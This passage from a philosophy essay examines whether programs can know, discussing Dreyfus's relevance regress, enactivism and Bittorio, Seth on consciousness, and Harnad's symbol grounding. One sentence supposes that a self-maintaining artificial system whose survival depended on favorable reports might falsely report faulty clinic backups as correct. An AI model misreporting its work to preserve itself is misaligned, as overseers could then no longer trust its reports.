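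Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, objected more generally to this way of arguing in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968), a reply to articles from 1965 and 1967 in which Dreyfus had already made many of the book's arguments. Papert argued that how thinking feels is poor evidence of how it works. When he looked at a clear blue sky, he could not tell from the experience that his retina is a mosaic of separate receptors. Similarly, the drinker may be unaware of checking any features while the brain checks hundreds.

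Dreyfus answers in the book that the claim about unconscious calculation is either an empirical claim without evidence or just an assumption that minds work like computers. That is a fair point about the burden of proof. But even if he is right about how people recognise milk, premise (2) also requires a reason to think that nothing could recognise it in some other way. For that, he relied on an argument about relevance.

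### The regress

Someone who bets on horses can usually go by each horse's age, jockey, past performance and competition. Dreyfus allows that a program restricted to such facts might do better than an average human bettor. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. The philosopher Charles Taylor, whom Dreyfus quotes on this example, adds that the jockey's mother may have died yesterday. People who come across such a fact can see that it matters. A programmer might want a program to do the same.

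1. The programmer stores the general fact that people often do less than their best just after a close relative dies.
2. The program has to find this fact when it considers a bet. The programmer could label it "horse racing", but it bears equally on exams, surgery and countless other things, and nobody could list them all in advance.
3. The program could search by topic instead, and collect everything it has about jockeys, men and horses. Then it also gets facts about centaurs, as well as the news that the jockey's second cousin has been elected dogcatcher in another city.
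4. So the program needs a rule for sorting what it has collected. "A death in the family matters" is a reasonable rule, but it fails for a jockey who had not spoken to his mother in twenty years. To know whether the exception applies, the program needs further facts, and it has to find and sort those too.

The program can never finish examining every fact that might matter, but if it leaves some out in advance, it will sometimes leave out the one that decides the race.

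Marvin Minsky, who headed MIT's AI laboratory, proposed to organise facts into *frames*. A frame is a stored description of a typical situation, such as a birthday party, that lists what normally matters in it. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, objects that a frame helps only after the program has recognised the situation. To recognise a birthday party, the program has to know that the candles matter and the carpet doesn't, so it needs a frame for recognising birthday parties, then a frame for selecting that frame, and so on. Ryle used the same kind of regress to argue that acting intelligently cannot always require consulting a rule first. The regress ends only if something responds to what is relevant without looking it up.

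Dreyfus thought that people never enter the regress. In his view, a bettor's desire to pick the winner is a way of seeing the race in which dangers stand out, rather than a separate fact that the bettor consults. That is why the bettor notices the jockey's name in the obituary column. Even some of Dreyfus's opponents thought he had found a real gap. He quotes Jerry Fodor, a leading computationalist, who wrote in 1983 that if someone asked why a digital computer should be able to do this sort of thing, "the answering silence would be deafening".

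Dreyfus sometimes calls his problem the frame problem, which can mislead because AI researchers used that name for something narrower. Salay separates the two in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*. Suppose someone moves a ball from one box to another. A program that works purely by logic must update the ball's location and also conclude that the fridge is still white and the stove still off. If each of these non-changes needs its own axiom, M possible actions and N attributes require M × N axioms, or 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 attributes. Logicians have since found a workable way to let a program assume that things stay the same unless an axiom specifies a change. But an engineer still has to foresee what each action *will* change, and the program still has to find the axioms that are relevant to the situation. The regress concerns this remaining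 difficulty, which is the relevance problem.

Papert replied to the regress that human bettors also leave out factors and lose money as a result. A proof that no finite machine can consider everything that might matter applies equally to people, so it shows at most that machines can't have superhuman intelligence. In the book Dreyfus grants that bettors are not omniscient, and compares the machine with a human "to whom the same information was available". That comparison is more reasonable, but it turns an argument about what is possible in principle into a question of how often people and programs notice the obituary, and Dreyfus had no figures for either.

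The other reply concerns context. Dreyfus had argued that the meaning of each word in a sentence depends on the context, and the context on the words, so a program would have to settle every word before it could settle any. Papert offered a pair of equations:

x + y = 101
x − y = 99

By the same reasoning, nobody could solve the two equations, because x depends on y and y depends on x. But adding the equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. Mutual dependence is a problem only for a procedure that has to settle one thing at a time. Papert used the term "unthinkable fallacy" for the mistake of declaring a procedure impossible because one cannot think how it would work.

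Papert is right about the circle between words and context. The equations don't answer the regress, though, because whoever wrote them down had already selected everything relevant to solving them. To answer it, he would have needed a program that selects the relevant facts without another look-up, and he didn't describe one.

### Brooks's robots and Pengi

By 2007 some AI researchers had accepted much of what Dreyfus said, but he thought they had failed as well. Rodney Brooks, at MIT, built mobile robots that had no inner map of their surroundings and constantly consulted their sensors instead. His slogan was that the best model of the world is the world itself. Such a robot has no stored description that could go out of date, so the narrow frame problem doesn't arise for it. Dreyfus calls this an important advance. But the robots learned nothing and responded only to fixed features that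 their sensors could pick up, so Brooks's choice of sensors determined what could matter to them.

Phil Agre and David Chapman wrote a program called Pengi to play the video game Pengo, in which the player and some penguins kick blocks of ice at each other. Pengi responded to roles that different blocks could fill at different times, such as the block that is near enough to kick, rather than keeping track of each block as an object with a position. Dreyfus admired this, and admitted that Agre had in one way understood Heidegger better than Dreyfus himself had. People absorbed in a task do seem to deal with things as *for* something (a door as a way out, say) before they think of them as objects with properties. But when a block in the right role came close, Pengi followed a rule to kick it. Only a few things could matter in the game, and the programmers knew all of them beforehand.

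So in his view both projects avoided the relevance problem without solving it. This seems right. The robots lacked a kind of learning, since nothing they experienced could change what counted as relevant. Their limited sensors can't have been the problem, because evolution has also fixed what human eyes and ears can pick up. Brooks's robots already had bodies of a sort, and having them did not help.

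### Freeman's rabbits and a body like ours

Dreyfus found the kind of learning he wanted in the work of the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who recorded electrical activity in the brains of rabbits as they smelled things. Dreyfus retells Freeman's model roughly as follows. A hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds a carrot. The connections between neurons that were active together then strengthen, by an amount that depends on how well the carrot satisfied the rabbit's need. The next time the rabbit is hungry and meets a similar smell, its whole olfactory bulb becomes active, not just a small group of carrot-detecting cells. The activity then settles into a particular pattern, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts. Freeman called such a pattern an *attractor*. When the rabbit learns a new smell, the patterns for all the old ones shift a little too.

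Freeman took these patterns to reflect what a smell means to a particular rabbit, given its history, and denied that they represent smells. Salay reports that the pattern for a given smell lasted only a few days, even when the experimenters kept everything the same.

Dreyfus thought this showed how the regress could end without magic. The rabbit's past has shaped its brain so that the smell of carrots directly makes it ready to eat, without its first retrieving a description of carrots and checking whether it applies. If eating goes badly, its brain shifts into a different pattern. He thought people cope in much the same way. A teacher ignores the chalk dust in the corners, reads the chalk marks on the blackboard and opens a window when the room gets too warm, without sorting through facts about the room. Even the bettor's ability to spot an unusual but decisive fact no longer seemed mysterious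 to him.

But Freeman had also programmed his model on a digital computer, and Dreyfus did not object. He wrote that because the brain jumps from one distinct pattern to another, a digital computer can model the jumps. In a note he recommended adding a form of reinforcement learning, in which the system learns to predict a reward and changes course when the prediction suddenly falls. He no longer treated the digital computer itself as the obstacle, though he left open whether a program built on this model would behave intelligently.

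In 2007, Dreyfus thought that such a program would have to be tuned to what matters to people, which depends on their needs, their size, how they move, what hurts them and the culture they grew up in. To act intelligently in the human world, it would therefore need a detailed model of a body very much like a human one, and he thought nobody had any chance of building such a model.

This conclusion fits premise (2) badly. A *model* of a body is more software, so if a good enough model would do, a purely computational system could in principle be the kind of subject Dreyfus had in mind, and the difficulty is an engineering one. Dreyfus is stricter in the 1972 book, where he denies that a programmed digital computer could reproduce a human body. But he sees no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial embodied agent, provided its components were sufficiently like a human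 being's. Dreyfus does not say in either text that only a living thing can know.

Requiring a body "very much like ours" is also too strong. A rabbit's body is not very much like ours, yet the rabbit is Dreyfus's own example of a creature that responds directly to what matters. So a human-like body may be necessary for finding relevant what humans do, but it can't be necessary for finding anything relevant at all. Someone who wants a program to monitor a clinic's backups might not need it to understand what matters at a birthday party.

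Salay accepts that the regress defeats disembodied models but objects to Dreyfus's further inference that everyday coping involves no representations and that the science of mind should give them no basic role, a thesis called Replacement. Salay replies that Dreyfus never showed that an embodied system can't also use representations. Even if thinking grows out of skills that involve no representations, it may have features that those skills lack, just as a dance can follow a piece of music although movement in general does not. If Salay is right, the argument from relevance does not support Replacement, and a robot that learns inner models of its surroundings could still meet Dreyfus's demands.

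In Salay's version, running on hardware is not enough for a system to be embodied, because the system might still get its knowledge from a database that somebody else made. It has to learn over time through its own body parts, which rules out a program on a server. But Salay also tentatively suggests testing whether a model of cognition is embodied enough by checking that the frame problem does not even arise for it. It is far from clear that only things with body parts can pass that test.

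### The machines of 2026

When Dreyfus wrote the book, machines could recognise between 20 and 100 distinct sound patterns, and he thought further progress in speech recognition unlikely. His reason was that people hear the same sound as different phonemes depending on what they expect the speaker to mean, which is true. He argued that recognising speech requires anticipating the whole, and that only a being with a body can anticipate in the required way. Phones now take dictation from any user without having bodies, so at least one of those two claims is false.

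Robots have improved too, though they are a less clear case. In 1972 Dreyfus repeated a rumour that an elaborate robot arm Minsky had built by 1965 had still not been programmed to move. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) describes models such as OpenVLA and pi-0, which learn to control robots from recordings of real robot movements together with camera images and language. Dreyfus could claim this as partial support for his view, because these models learn from what bodies do instead of from the geometry of arms, but what they learn is still a set of connection strengths in a digital computer.

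The best recent evidence on Dreyfus's side comes from tasks that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 simple questions. In one question, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all four variants right four times each, for a total of sixteen correct answers. The five models averaged 85.8%, and the best model reached 92.4%.

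Some of this drop is arithmetic. If a model had a 97% chance of being right each time, and its errors were independent, it would give sixteen correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The best models do better than that because their errors are concentrated in certain questions.

Errors of visual perception made up about 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. About a sixth of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined involved something partly hidden, which recalls Dreyfus's example of a house whose back is out of view. Letting a model reason for longer helped little on visual tasks. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon moved from low to high effort, its consistency rose by 42 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 points on visual ones. Human volunteers showed the opposite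 pattern from the models, doing best on the visual questions and worst on the mathematical and verbal ones.

Dreyfus noted this irony in 1972, when he wrote that computers did well at the supposedly higher functions and badly at those that people share with animals. The irony remains now that, as Kelly and colleagues note, AI has helped make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

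I would not put much weight on it as evidence about bodies, however.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong when they were compiling the test, so the questions cover known weaknesses. They also didn't measure whether people can give sixteen correct answers in a row. Single human raters got about 91% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Models are also improving at these tasks without acquiring bodies. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on the consistency measure, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%.

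In 8% of the wrong answers, the model ignored a relevant change to a question and answered the familiar version, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different. This looks very much like applying the wrong frame, but people do it too. When Kelly and colleagues asked about an event that never happened, three out of four human raters named a real treaty.

### Do learned networks answer the regress?

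The regress arises for a program that has to look up which of its stored facts are relevant. Present language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network that represents each word as lists of numbers, and they don't do this lookup. To work out how much the word "mother" should affect its processing of "jockey", the network multiplies the numbers in one list by the matching numbers in another and adds the products. The lists (2, 1) and (3, 1) give 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7, while (2, 1) and (0, 1) give only 1. The smaller the sum, the less influence the word has. Real lists are much longer. Training has already adjusted the connections that produce these numbers, and the network applies no further rule about which connections to use in a given case.

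So the regress stops in the network the same way it does in Freeman's rabbit. In both cases, past experience has shaped a physical system so that an input directly produces a response that fits the context. If the regress can legitimately stop there for the rabbit, it is hard to see why it can't for the network.

The network still follows explicit rules, as a critic might point out, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, and the regress was about rules for sorting facts about jockeys. Papert drew this distinction in 1968, when he observed that the instructions in a program that recognises blocks look nothing like a rule about blocks. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later made a similar point about networks in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, where they noted that the units between a network's input and output need not stand for any features a person would recognise.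 Such a network doesn't depend on the assumption Dreyfus had attacked, that the world can be broken up into separate, context-free facts.

Stopping the regress doesn't guarantee that the network picks out the right things, and that has to be tested case by case. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) tests language models on the frame problem with a written prompt. Any test of this form is limited because whoever writes the prompt has already decided which facts to include. A harder test would be to give a model the racing form and an ordinary day's newspapers and check whether it finds the obituary.

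Some of Dreyfus's successors accept most of this but say that it misses the point. According to *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), deep learning avoids the problem of relying on explicit rules, but it reduces relevance to a calculation and never *cares* about anything. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) argues that Dreyfus's criticism covered networks as well as symbolic programs, and attributes language models' false statements to their lack of any grounding in a lived world. This explanation of false statements is risky, because people also make confident false statements, as the raters did about the treaty. The claim about caring is safer because it never depended on performance, and a model that scored 100% on every test might still care about nothing.

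Dreyfus tried to explain what caring adds. A machine, he wrote, has a table of objectives that it must check at intervals, whereas a person's concerns shape what the person notices all the time. This described the programs of 1972 well, but it doesn't fit a trained network, which checks no such table when it answers a question. The objective shaped the network's connections during training.

His other contrast holds up better. People often don't know what they need until they find it. A man who falls in love comes to need a particular woman he did not need before, and much of his world looks different as a result. The developers of a network choose what they train it to do, and the network doesn't discover that it needed something else.

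Even so, linking needs to knowledge takes a further argument. The regress was supposed to provide one, because without needs there would be no way to select what is relevant, and without that selection there would be no knowledge. If a network can select what is relevant without needing anything, the regress no longer shows that knowledge requires needs. A defender of premise (2) can still say that a fact is relevant only *to* someone, and that nothing is relevant to a network. But they must then explain why a being has to need something before it can be right or wrong about anything, and Dreyfus's account of skill does not explain that.

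## Varela and the enactivists on life and having something at stake

Francisco Varela and the enactivists who followed him looked to the living cell for the missing link between needs and knowledge. A cell has to keep working to exist, so things can go well or badly for the cell itself. Enactivists think no current program is in this position.

### How a cell makes itself

In the early 1970s Varela and his former teacher Humberto Maturana coined the word *autopoiesis* ("self-production") for the process by which a living cell continuously makes and maintains its own parts and boundary. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes three activities that make up this process.

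- The cell's metabolism turns nutrients into large molecules, such as proteins and the lipids of the membrane.
- These molecules fold into working shapes and assemble into larger structures, which they can do only in a fluid with the right chemical balance.
- Proteins in the membrane maintain that balance by letting nutrients in and waste out.

A cell's metabolism needs enzymes, which are folded proteins, and nutrients, which come in through the membrane. If one of these processes stops, the others soon stop too. Enactivists call this mutual dependence *closure*. The cell is closed only in this sense, because it still needs a constant supply of matter and energy from outside. A candle flame also draws in fuel and keeps itself going, but it doesn't make its own wax or wick.

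A bacterium in water with more sugar on one side swims towards the sugar and digests it. A chemist could describe every molecule involved without using the word "food". Evan Thompson, whom Mendes Gonçalves quotes on this example, argues that sugar is food only in relation to the bacterium's metabolism. The chemistry matters, since the bacterium couldn't feed on a molecule that couldn't cross its membrane, but chemistry alone doesn't make sugar good for any living being. Enactivists use the term *sense-making* for a living being's evaluation of its surroundings as good or bad for its own continuation.

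Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, objected that autopoiesis alone is not enough for sense-making. A cell either produces itself or it doesn't, so the concept distinguishes only between being alive and being dead. Suppose two bacteria are in water that is slowly turning acidic, and one carries on until its membrane fails while the other swims away as the acidity rises. Both are fully alive until the first one dies, but only the second treats slightly acidic water as *worse* than neutral water. Di Paolo used the term *adaptivity* for the second bacterium's ability to register that it is approaching the limits of what it can survive and act to turn back. Thompson accepted the correction and concluded that sense-making requires both autopoiesis and adaptivity.

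Adaptivity is easier to build than self-production. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low does something very similar to adapting. So if the vacuum cleaner doesn't make sense of its surroundings, the reason must be that it doesn't produce itself.

### Bittorio

The enactivists used a computer program to illustrate how a system could have a world of its own. Varela (1988) introduced the program, called Bittorio, in *Structural coupling and the origin of meaning in a simple cellular automation*.

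1. Eighty cells form a ring. Each cell is either 0 or 1, and the starting pattern is random.
2. At every tick, all the cells update together by the same rule. A cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. That makes 2 × 4 = 8 cases, so a string of eight digits, such as 10010000, gives the whole rule.
3. Left alone, the ring does one of four things, depending on the rule. All its cells become the same, or it settles into fixed stripes, or it repeats a cycle, or it keeps changing with no visible pattern.
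4. Varela then drops the ring into a "soup" of random 0s and 1s. When a cell bumps into a digit, it takes on that digit.

In a uniform ring the disturbance disappears, and in a chaotic ring its effect can't be seen. A ring with stripes or cycles can switch from one stable pattern to another. Under the rule 10010000, one disturbance switches the pattern and a second disturbance of the same cell switches it back, so only an odd number of disturbances leaves a lasting change. A digit counts as a disturbance only if it differs from the cell's present state and so flips it. Under another rule, 01101110, only two disturbances in a row at the same place change the pattern.

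In *The Embodied Mind*, Varela, Thompson and Rosch stress that they never programmed Bittorio to recognise odd sequences. They gave it an internal dynamics and a way of interacting with its surroundings, and odd sequences came to matter to it. They call this a minimal kind of interpretation and contrast it with a digital computer, where a designer assigns the meaning of each keystroke. They add that they are not suggesting such a simple system experiences a world.

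Bittorio tells odd from even, much as Block's counting machine and the clinic's checker do. The enactivists' example of a system that brings forth its own significance is therefore hard to distinguish by its behavior from two standard examples of mere mechanism. Varela and colleagues would say that Bittorio came about differently, since Block wrote a table for counting and nobody designed Bittorio to count. But Varela did choose the rules and how the ring interacts with the soup, and he passed over the rings in which nothing interesting happened.

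Bittorio also cannot get anything wrong. If a ring failed to switch after three disturbances, a programmer might suspect a bug, but the ring would not have made a mistake by any standard of its own. Varela comes close to admitting this when he writes that the world of relevance "becomes apparent to an observer".

Bittorio is also software, which is a problem for the enactivists. If odd sequences really are significant for Bittorio, then something can be significant for a program. Enactivists can avoid this conclusion by treating Bittorio as only a model of how significance arises, but then it doesn't show that closure and contact with an environment are enough to produce any. Varela (1997) took a similar position on simulations of life in general, writing that they "can only be a help, not a reconstitution". Later enactivists have a better answer, which is that nothing is good or bad for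 Bittorio because no sequence of digits can destroy the ring. This protects the theory, but it means that Bittorio was never an example of sense-making.

### The argument against programs

The enactivist case has two premises. A being's existence is *precarious* if it would end unless the being kept working to maintain itself.

(a) A standard holds for a being only if it comes from that being's own precarious existence.

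(b) Programs have no precarious existence of their own, only standards that people have assigned to them.

So nothing is right or wrong *for* a program.

Together with premise (1) of the main argument, this means that no program is a knowing subject.

Froese supports (b) by arguing that present AI systems don't even mark themselves off as individuals. A bacterium does this by making its own membrane, but when researchers evolve robots by artificial selection, for example, they decide what counts as one individual before the selection starts. It is even harder to say what the individual would be with a language model, since it could be the file of learned connection strengths, one of the many running copies, or a single conversation.

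Jaeger supports (b) by arguing that an algorithm always works on someone's behalf. A self-driving car may choose its own route, but people decided that it should drive. A language model did not set its own task of completing text. (Rafiee and Sutton distinguish whether a system evaluates its own behaviour from whether its criteria are its own, and Jaeger's point concerns the criteria.) An organism's basic goal, to go on existing, comes from how it is organised.

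Jaeger argues that putting the algorithm in a robot would not help. Engineers keep software and hardware as separate as they can, so that the same computer can run many programs. A cell has no such separation. Its genes code for the enzymes that read them, and those enzymes work only after folding into the right shape. No gene specifies that shape, which depends on the state of the whole cell. A robot's program neither builds nor maintains the computer it runs on. Jaeger concludes that no purely algorithmic system can have agency, and predicts that if anyone ever creates artificial general intelligence, it will come from a biological laboratory.

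Most of this description is accurate, but the conclusion depends heavily on how agency is defined. If agency requires self-manufacture, then programs that don't manufacture themselves have no agency, but a critic can accept this and still ask why knowing should require that kind of agency. Jaeger's claims about what algorithms can't do are riskier. One is that a purely syntactic system contains no double-entendres, but current language models explain double-entendres readily. Jaeger could call that mimicry, but then the claim would be about what lies behind the behaviour, and no behaviour could count against it.

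### Where a bacterium's standards come from

Enactivists have not always thought that a cell has standards. Maturana and Varela originally described living things as machines without purposes, and held that biologists who speak of purposes are describing their own point of view. *Living systems* compares Maturana's autopoietic approach with the later enactive one on this issue. Barrett asks whether the enactivists' later turn to value gives biology genuine purposes or only better explains why organisms seem to have them, and finds that adding adaptivity leaves the question open. If organisms only seem to have purposes, then a bacterium's standards, like a program's, exist only for an observer.

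Even if the bacterium does have standards, a critic can object that they too came from outside. Natural selection shaped the receptors that make the bacterium swim towards sugar, and the bacterium never chose to value staying alive. Jaeger writes of an organism's drive to survive that "nobody told it to do so", but this is true only because natural selection is not a person.

The enactivists' best answer is that evolutionary history is irrelevant. If a bacterium came together by chance, identical to an ordinary one in every molecule, it would have no ancestors, so selection could not have given it a standard for what is good or bad for it. It would still die without food, so that standard would come from how it works now.

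This answer is good, but it also supports the case for programs. If a bacterium's history doesn't matter, neither does a program's, so a network's standards could be its own even though developers trained it. The words about people assigning standards therefore add nothing to (b). The remaining claim is that programs aren't precarious.

Honeybees pose a different problem for the answer. A worker bee that stings a mammal usually dies. If its own survival sets the standard, stinging a mammal to defend the hive is usually a mistake. Jaeger explains most such sacrifices by their benefit to offspring and other relatives. That explains why selection favours them, but it reintroduces the evolutionary history that was supposed to be irrelevant. An enactivist could reply that the hive is the self-maintaining unit. That kind of reply is harder to make for a Pacific salmon, which spawns once and dies.

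Programs may be precarious too. Developers withdraw programs that perform badly, so whether a program continues to exist can depend on how well it does. An enactivist will reply that the developers do the maintaining. A program can also sit on a disk for a year without loss, while a bacterium that stops working usually falls apart. But some bacteria form spores that lie dormant for years with hardly any metabolism and then revive, so being able to stop and restart can't be the difference. The remaining difference is real: a bacterium makes its own parts and a program doesn't. But it is not obvious why that should decide whether something can be mistaken.

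### Surviving and getting it right

In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it cannot metabolise. This is a kind of error by the standard of the bacterium's own survival, and it is the enactivists' best example of something going wrong for a very simple being.

Knowledge needs a standard of truth, however, and survival doesn't always favour truth. Suppose that one rustle in a hundred is a fox, that running away uses 1 unit of a rabbit's energy, and that staying put when there is a fox loses it 1,000 units. Staying put then loses the rabbit an average of 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10 units per rustle, so it should run every time. If its running expresses something like the belief "fox!", that belief is good for the rabbit even though it is false 99 times out of 100. An enactivist could say that the rabbit only takes it that there *might* be a fox, which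 is true. But the rabbit would run either way, so nothing about survival makes that the correct reading.

Nor can survival explain what is wrong with a harmless error, such as the mathematician's miscounted primes, so something else has to.

In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), the philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers don't "give a damn". Lancaster University's *The Prospects for AI* explains that he meant a computer has no sense of self, and so no sense of being diminished or enlarged by what happens to it. Some stories make sense only to someone who knows what it is to be ashamed or embarrassed. Haugeland gave the example of a story that nobody could translate properly into German without seeing why it was embarrassing. If he is right, understanding language requires having feelings about oneself.

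Programs now translate embarrassing stories quite well, so the complaint must be about understanding rather than translation. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, applies this version of it to language models and argues that caring and being able to take responsibility make understanding possible.

Taking responsibility could supply the standard of truth that survival doesn't. A mathematician who gives a damn about the count of primes will recheck it when a colleague finds one that was missed, even if nothing else depends on the answer. But this standard comes from the mathematician's commitment to getting the count right, not from their metabolism. A bacterium has a precarious existence but makes no such commitment, so a precarious existence is not enough to supply the standard. To show that it is *necessary*, as (a) claims, an enactivist has to argue that only something that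 can die can care about the truth.

Enactivists argue that a being to which nothing mattered would have no reason to care about truth, and that things first came to matter with the need to stay alive. The second claim is plausible as a history of how caring arose on Earth, but it doesn't show that caring couldn't arise in another way. A defender could say that a program which withdraws a refuted answer only behaves as if it cared. That may be true, but the enactivist argument was supposed to explain why, and the defender seems only to be repeating that programs aren't alive.

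### Do bacteria and plants know things?

Many enactivists hold that every living system has some degree of mind and that only living things have minds, a view Mendes Gonçalves calls *biopsychism*. For them, a bacterium swimming towards sugar already shows cognition, and a nervous system only makes cognition more flexible and far-reaching.

If the bacterium knows where the sugar is, then knowing requires very little besides being alive. A seedling that bends towards a window would know where the light is, while a program that can explain how the seedling bends would know nothing. Some enactivists may accept this, but their sense of "know" would have little to do with whether anyone should trust the program's explanation.

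If the bacterium doesn't know where the sugar is, then knowing requires more than being alive, perhaps the ability to give reasons or accept correction. A critic can then ask whether something that isn't alive could meet this further requirement. The question is serious because language models produce reasons and revise their answers, though that doesn't settle whether they know anything.

The argument against software requires only that everything with a mind is alive. An enactivist could defend that claim while denying that bacteria have minds or know anything. But the bacterium is the enactivists' main evidence for a link between life and mind, and it shows at most that life is enough for a simple kind of evaluation, so it is no evidence that a mind requires life.

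### Seth's case concerns experience

The neuroscientist Anil Seth also ties the mind to life, but Seth's conclusion is about consciousness. In the essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (January 2026), Seth argues that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. In a longer paper, *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), Seth argues that computation is not sufficient for consciousness and that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. Seth concludes there that conscious AI is unlikely on current trends, but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

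Seth draws on *predictive processing*, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals and corrects the predictions when they fail. Critics have questioned both his use of this theory and the link he draws between consciousness and life. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes a more biological view of consciousness but thinks Seth's ambitious use of predictive processing is probably a wrong turn. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* considers it very unlikely that anyone can put convincing limits on what conscious beings could be made of. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, objects that it is not always clear which property animals have and computers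 lack, or why that property should matter.

Even if the critics are wrong, Seth's argument does little to support premise (2). Seth allows in the January essay that today's AI systems are arguably already intelligent, at least in some ways. Someone could agree with the whole essay and still believe that an unconscious program knows the temperature of a refrigerator. One would have to add that only a being capable of experience can know anything to get from Seth's conclusion to premise (2).

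### Simulating life and being alive

Jaeger thinks that algorithms can emulate the self-production of living things. John von Neumann showed decades ago that patterns in a cellular automaton, a grid of simple cells much like Bittorio's ring, can build copies of themselves. Other programs can rewrite their own rules. But Jaeger denies that such a simulation would be alive, for two reasons. The first comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who used a branch of mathematics called category theory to argue that every algorithmic simulation of an organism must be incomplete. The second is that software is separate from hardware.

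The simulated storm mentioned earlier leaves everything dry because getting things wet requires water. Adding requires only the right pattern of steps, so the simulated calculator really adds. The same is true of games, since people can really play one on a simulated Atari console, as a commenter on *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* points out.

A simulated storm gets nothing wet, and life seems to be similar. A simulated cell takes in only simulated sugar, while a power station keeps the actual computer running. Benthall (2026), in *Enactivism and the well-being of Artificial Intelligence*, tentatively suggests that for enactivists the mind is a matter of energy flows, not information. This would explain why a perfect simulation of a cell wouldn't be alive, but it doesn't follow that the simulation would know nothing. If a simulated mathematician proved a theorem, the proof would be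 real. Whether the mathematician would know the theorem depends on whether knowing requires being alive, which the storm comparison can't settle.

Some programs compete for real resources rather than simulated ones. In the early 1990s the biologist Thomas Ray filled a computer's memory with short programs that copied themselves, sometimes with errors, while another program erased old ones to make room. Programs soon evolved that could reproduce only by using their neighbours' instructions. The memory and the erasures were real, so these programs had a kind of precarious existence. Their need for outside electricity doesn't count against this, since bacteria also need sugar they don't produce. A stricter enactivist could point out that each program copied itself but never rebuilt its own parts, whereas a cell does so constantly.

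A machine that did rebuild its own parts would be a much stronger candidate, and few enactivists could rule it out. Mendes Gonçalves argues that on the enactivists' own principles, anything with the right self-producing and adaptive organisation would be alive and have a mind, whether it was made of carbon or silicon. Benthall agrees that enactivism allows for artificial life, but excludes present language models because they don't create themselves and have no drive of their own to continue. So the enactivist version of premise (2) should replace "bodily" with "self-maintaining", and it allows for artificial knowers.

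An artificial knower of this kind might be a poor choice to check the clinic's backups, because if its survival depended on favorable reports, it would have a reason of its own to print "all correct" even when the backups were faulty.

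## Whether symbols can have meaning without perception and action

The third argument for premise (2) is about meaning and doesn't depend on needs or on being alive. When the clinic's checker prints "all correct", the staff take the words to be about the patients' records. According to this argument, the words are about the records only because people read them that way, and a program's symbols could have a meaning of their own only if perception and action connected them to things.

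### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The symbol grounding problem*, asked how the meaning of a program's symbols could belong to the program and not be "just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He compared the program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each string of characters the learner looks up leads only to more strings. Someone who already speaks a language might make some progress, as scholars do with ancient scripts, because they know what people tend to write about. It would be harder to learn Chinese this way as a *first* language, a case that *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) retells. Harnad thought that a purely symbolic program is in the position of this first-language learner.

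His remedy starts from perception. A creature that looks at a horse forms an *iconic representation*, a kind of copy of the pattern the horse makes on its eyes, which lets it judge how alike two sights are. It also learns a *categorical representation*, which keeps only the features that separate horses from other things, so it can recognise other horses. Neither representation is an arbitrary symbol, because both depend on what horses look like. The creature can then attach the name "horse" to the category. Once it has also grounded "stripes", it can learn from a description that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and recognise a zebra the first time it sees one.

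So most words don't need grounding of their own. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) asks how many do. Suppose a dictionary contains these five entries:

- *hot*: not cold
- *cold*: not hot
- *water*: melted ice
- *ice*: water that has become very cold
- *steam*: water that has become very hot

*Hot* and *cold* form a circle, and so do *water* and *ice*. A learner who knows one word in each circle from experience, say *hot* and *water*, can work out the other three, assuming they understand the small words in the definitions. In general, the learner needs at least one word from every circle.

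Harnad's example gives good reason to think that meaning cannot come entirely from definitions. It doesn't show that the rest must come from the learner's own senses, as premise (2) requires. Even if it must, Harnad's remedy needs only sensors and a way to learn categories, which is much less than a living body or a body like ours.

### The Chinese room is a different argument

Harnad built on a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagines being locked in a room with baskets of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. Searle, who knows no Chinese, matches the shapes against the rules and passes out other shapes, which the people outside read as fluent answers. He still doesn't understand any Chinese. Since he does everything a computer would do if it ran the same rules as a program, he concludes that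 running a program is not enough for understanding.

One reply is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and baskets. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and work outdoors, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. (Critics respond that the memorised system might understand things that Searle doesn't.)

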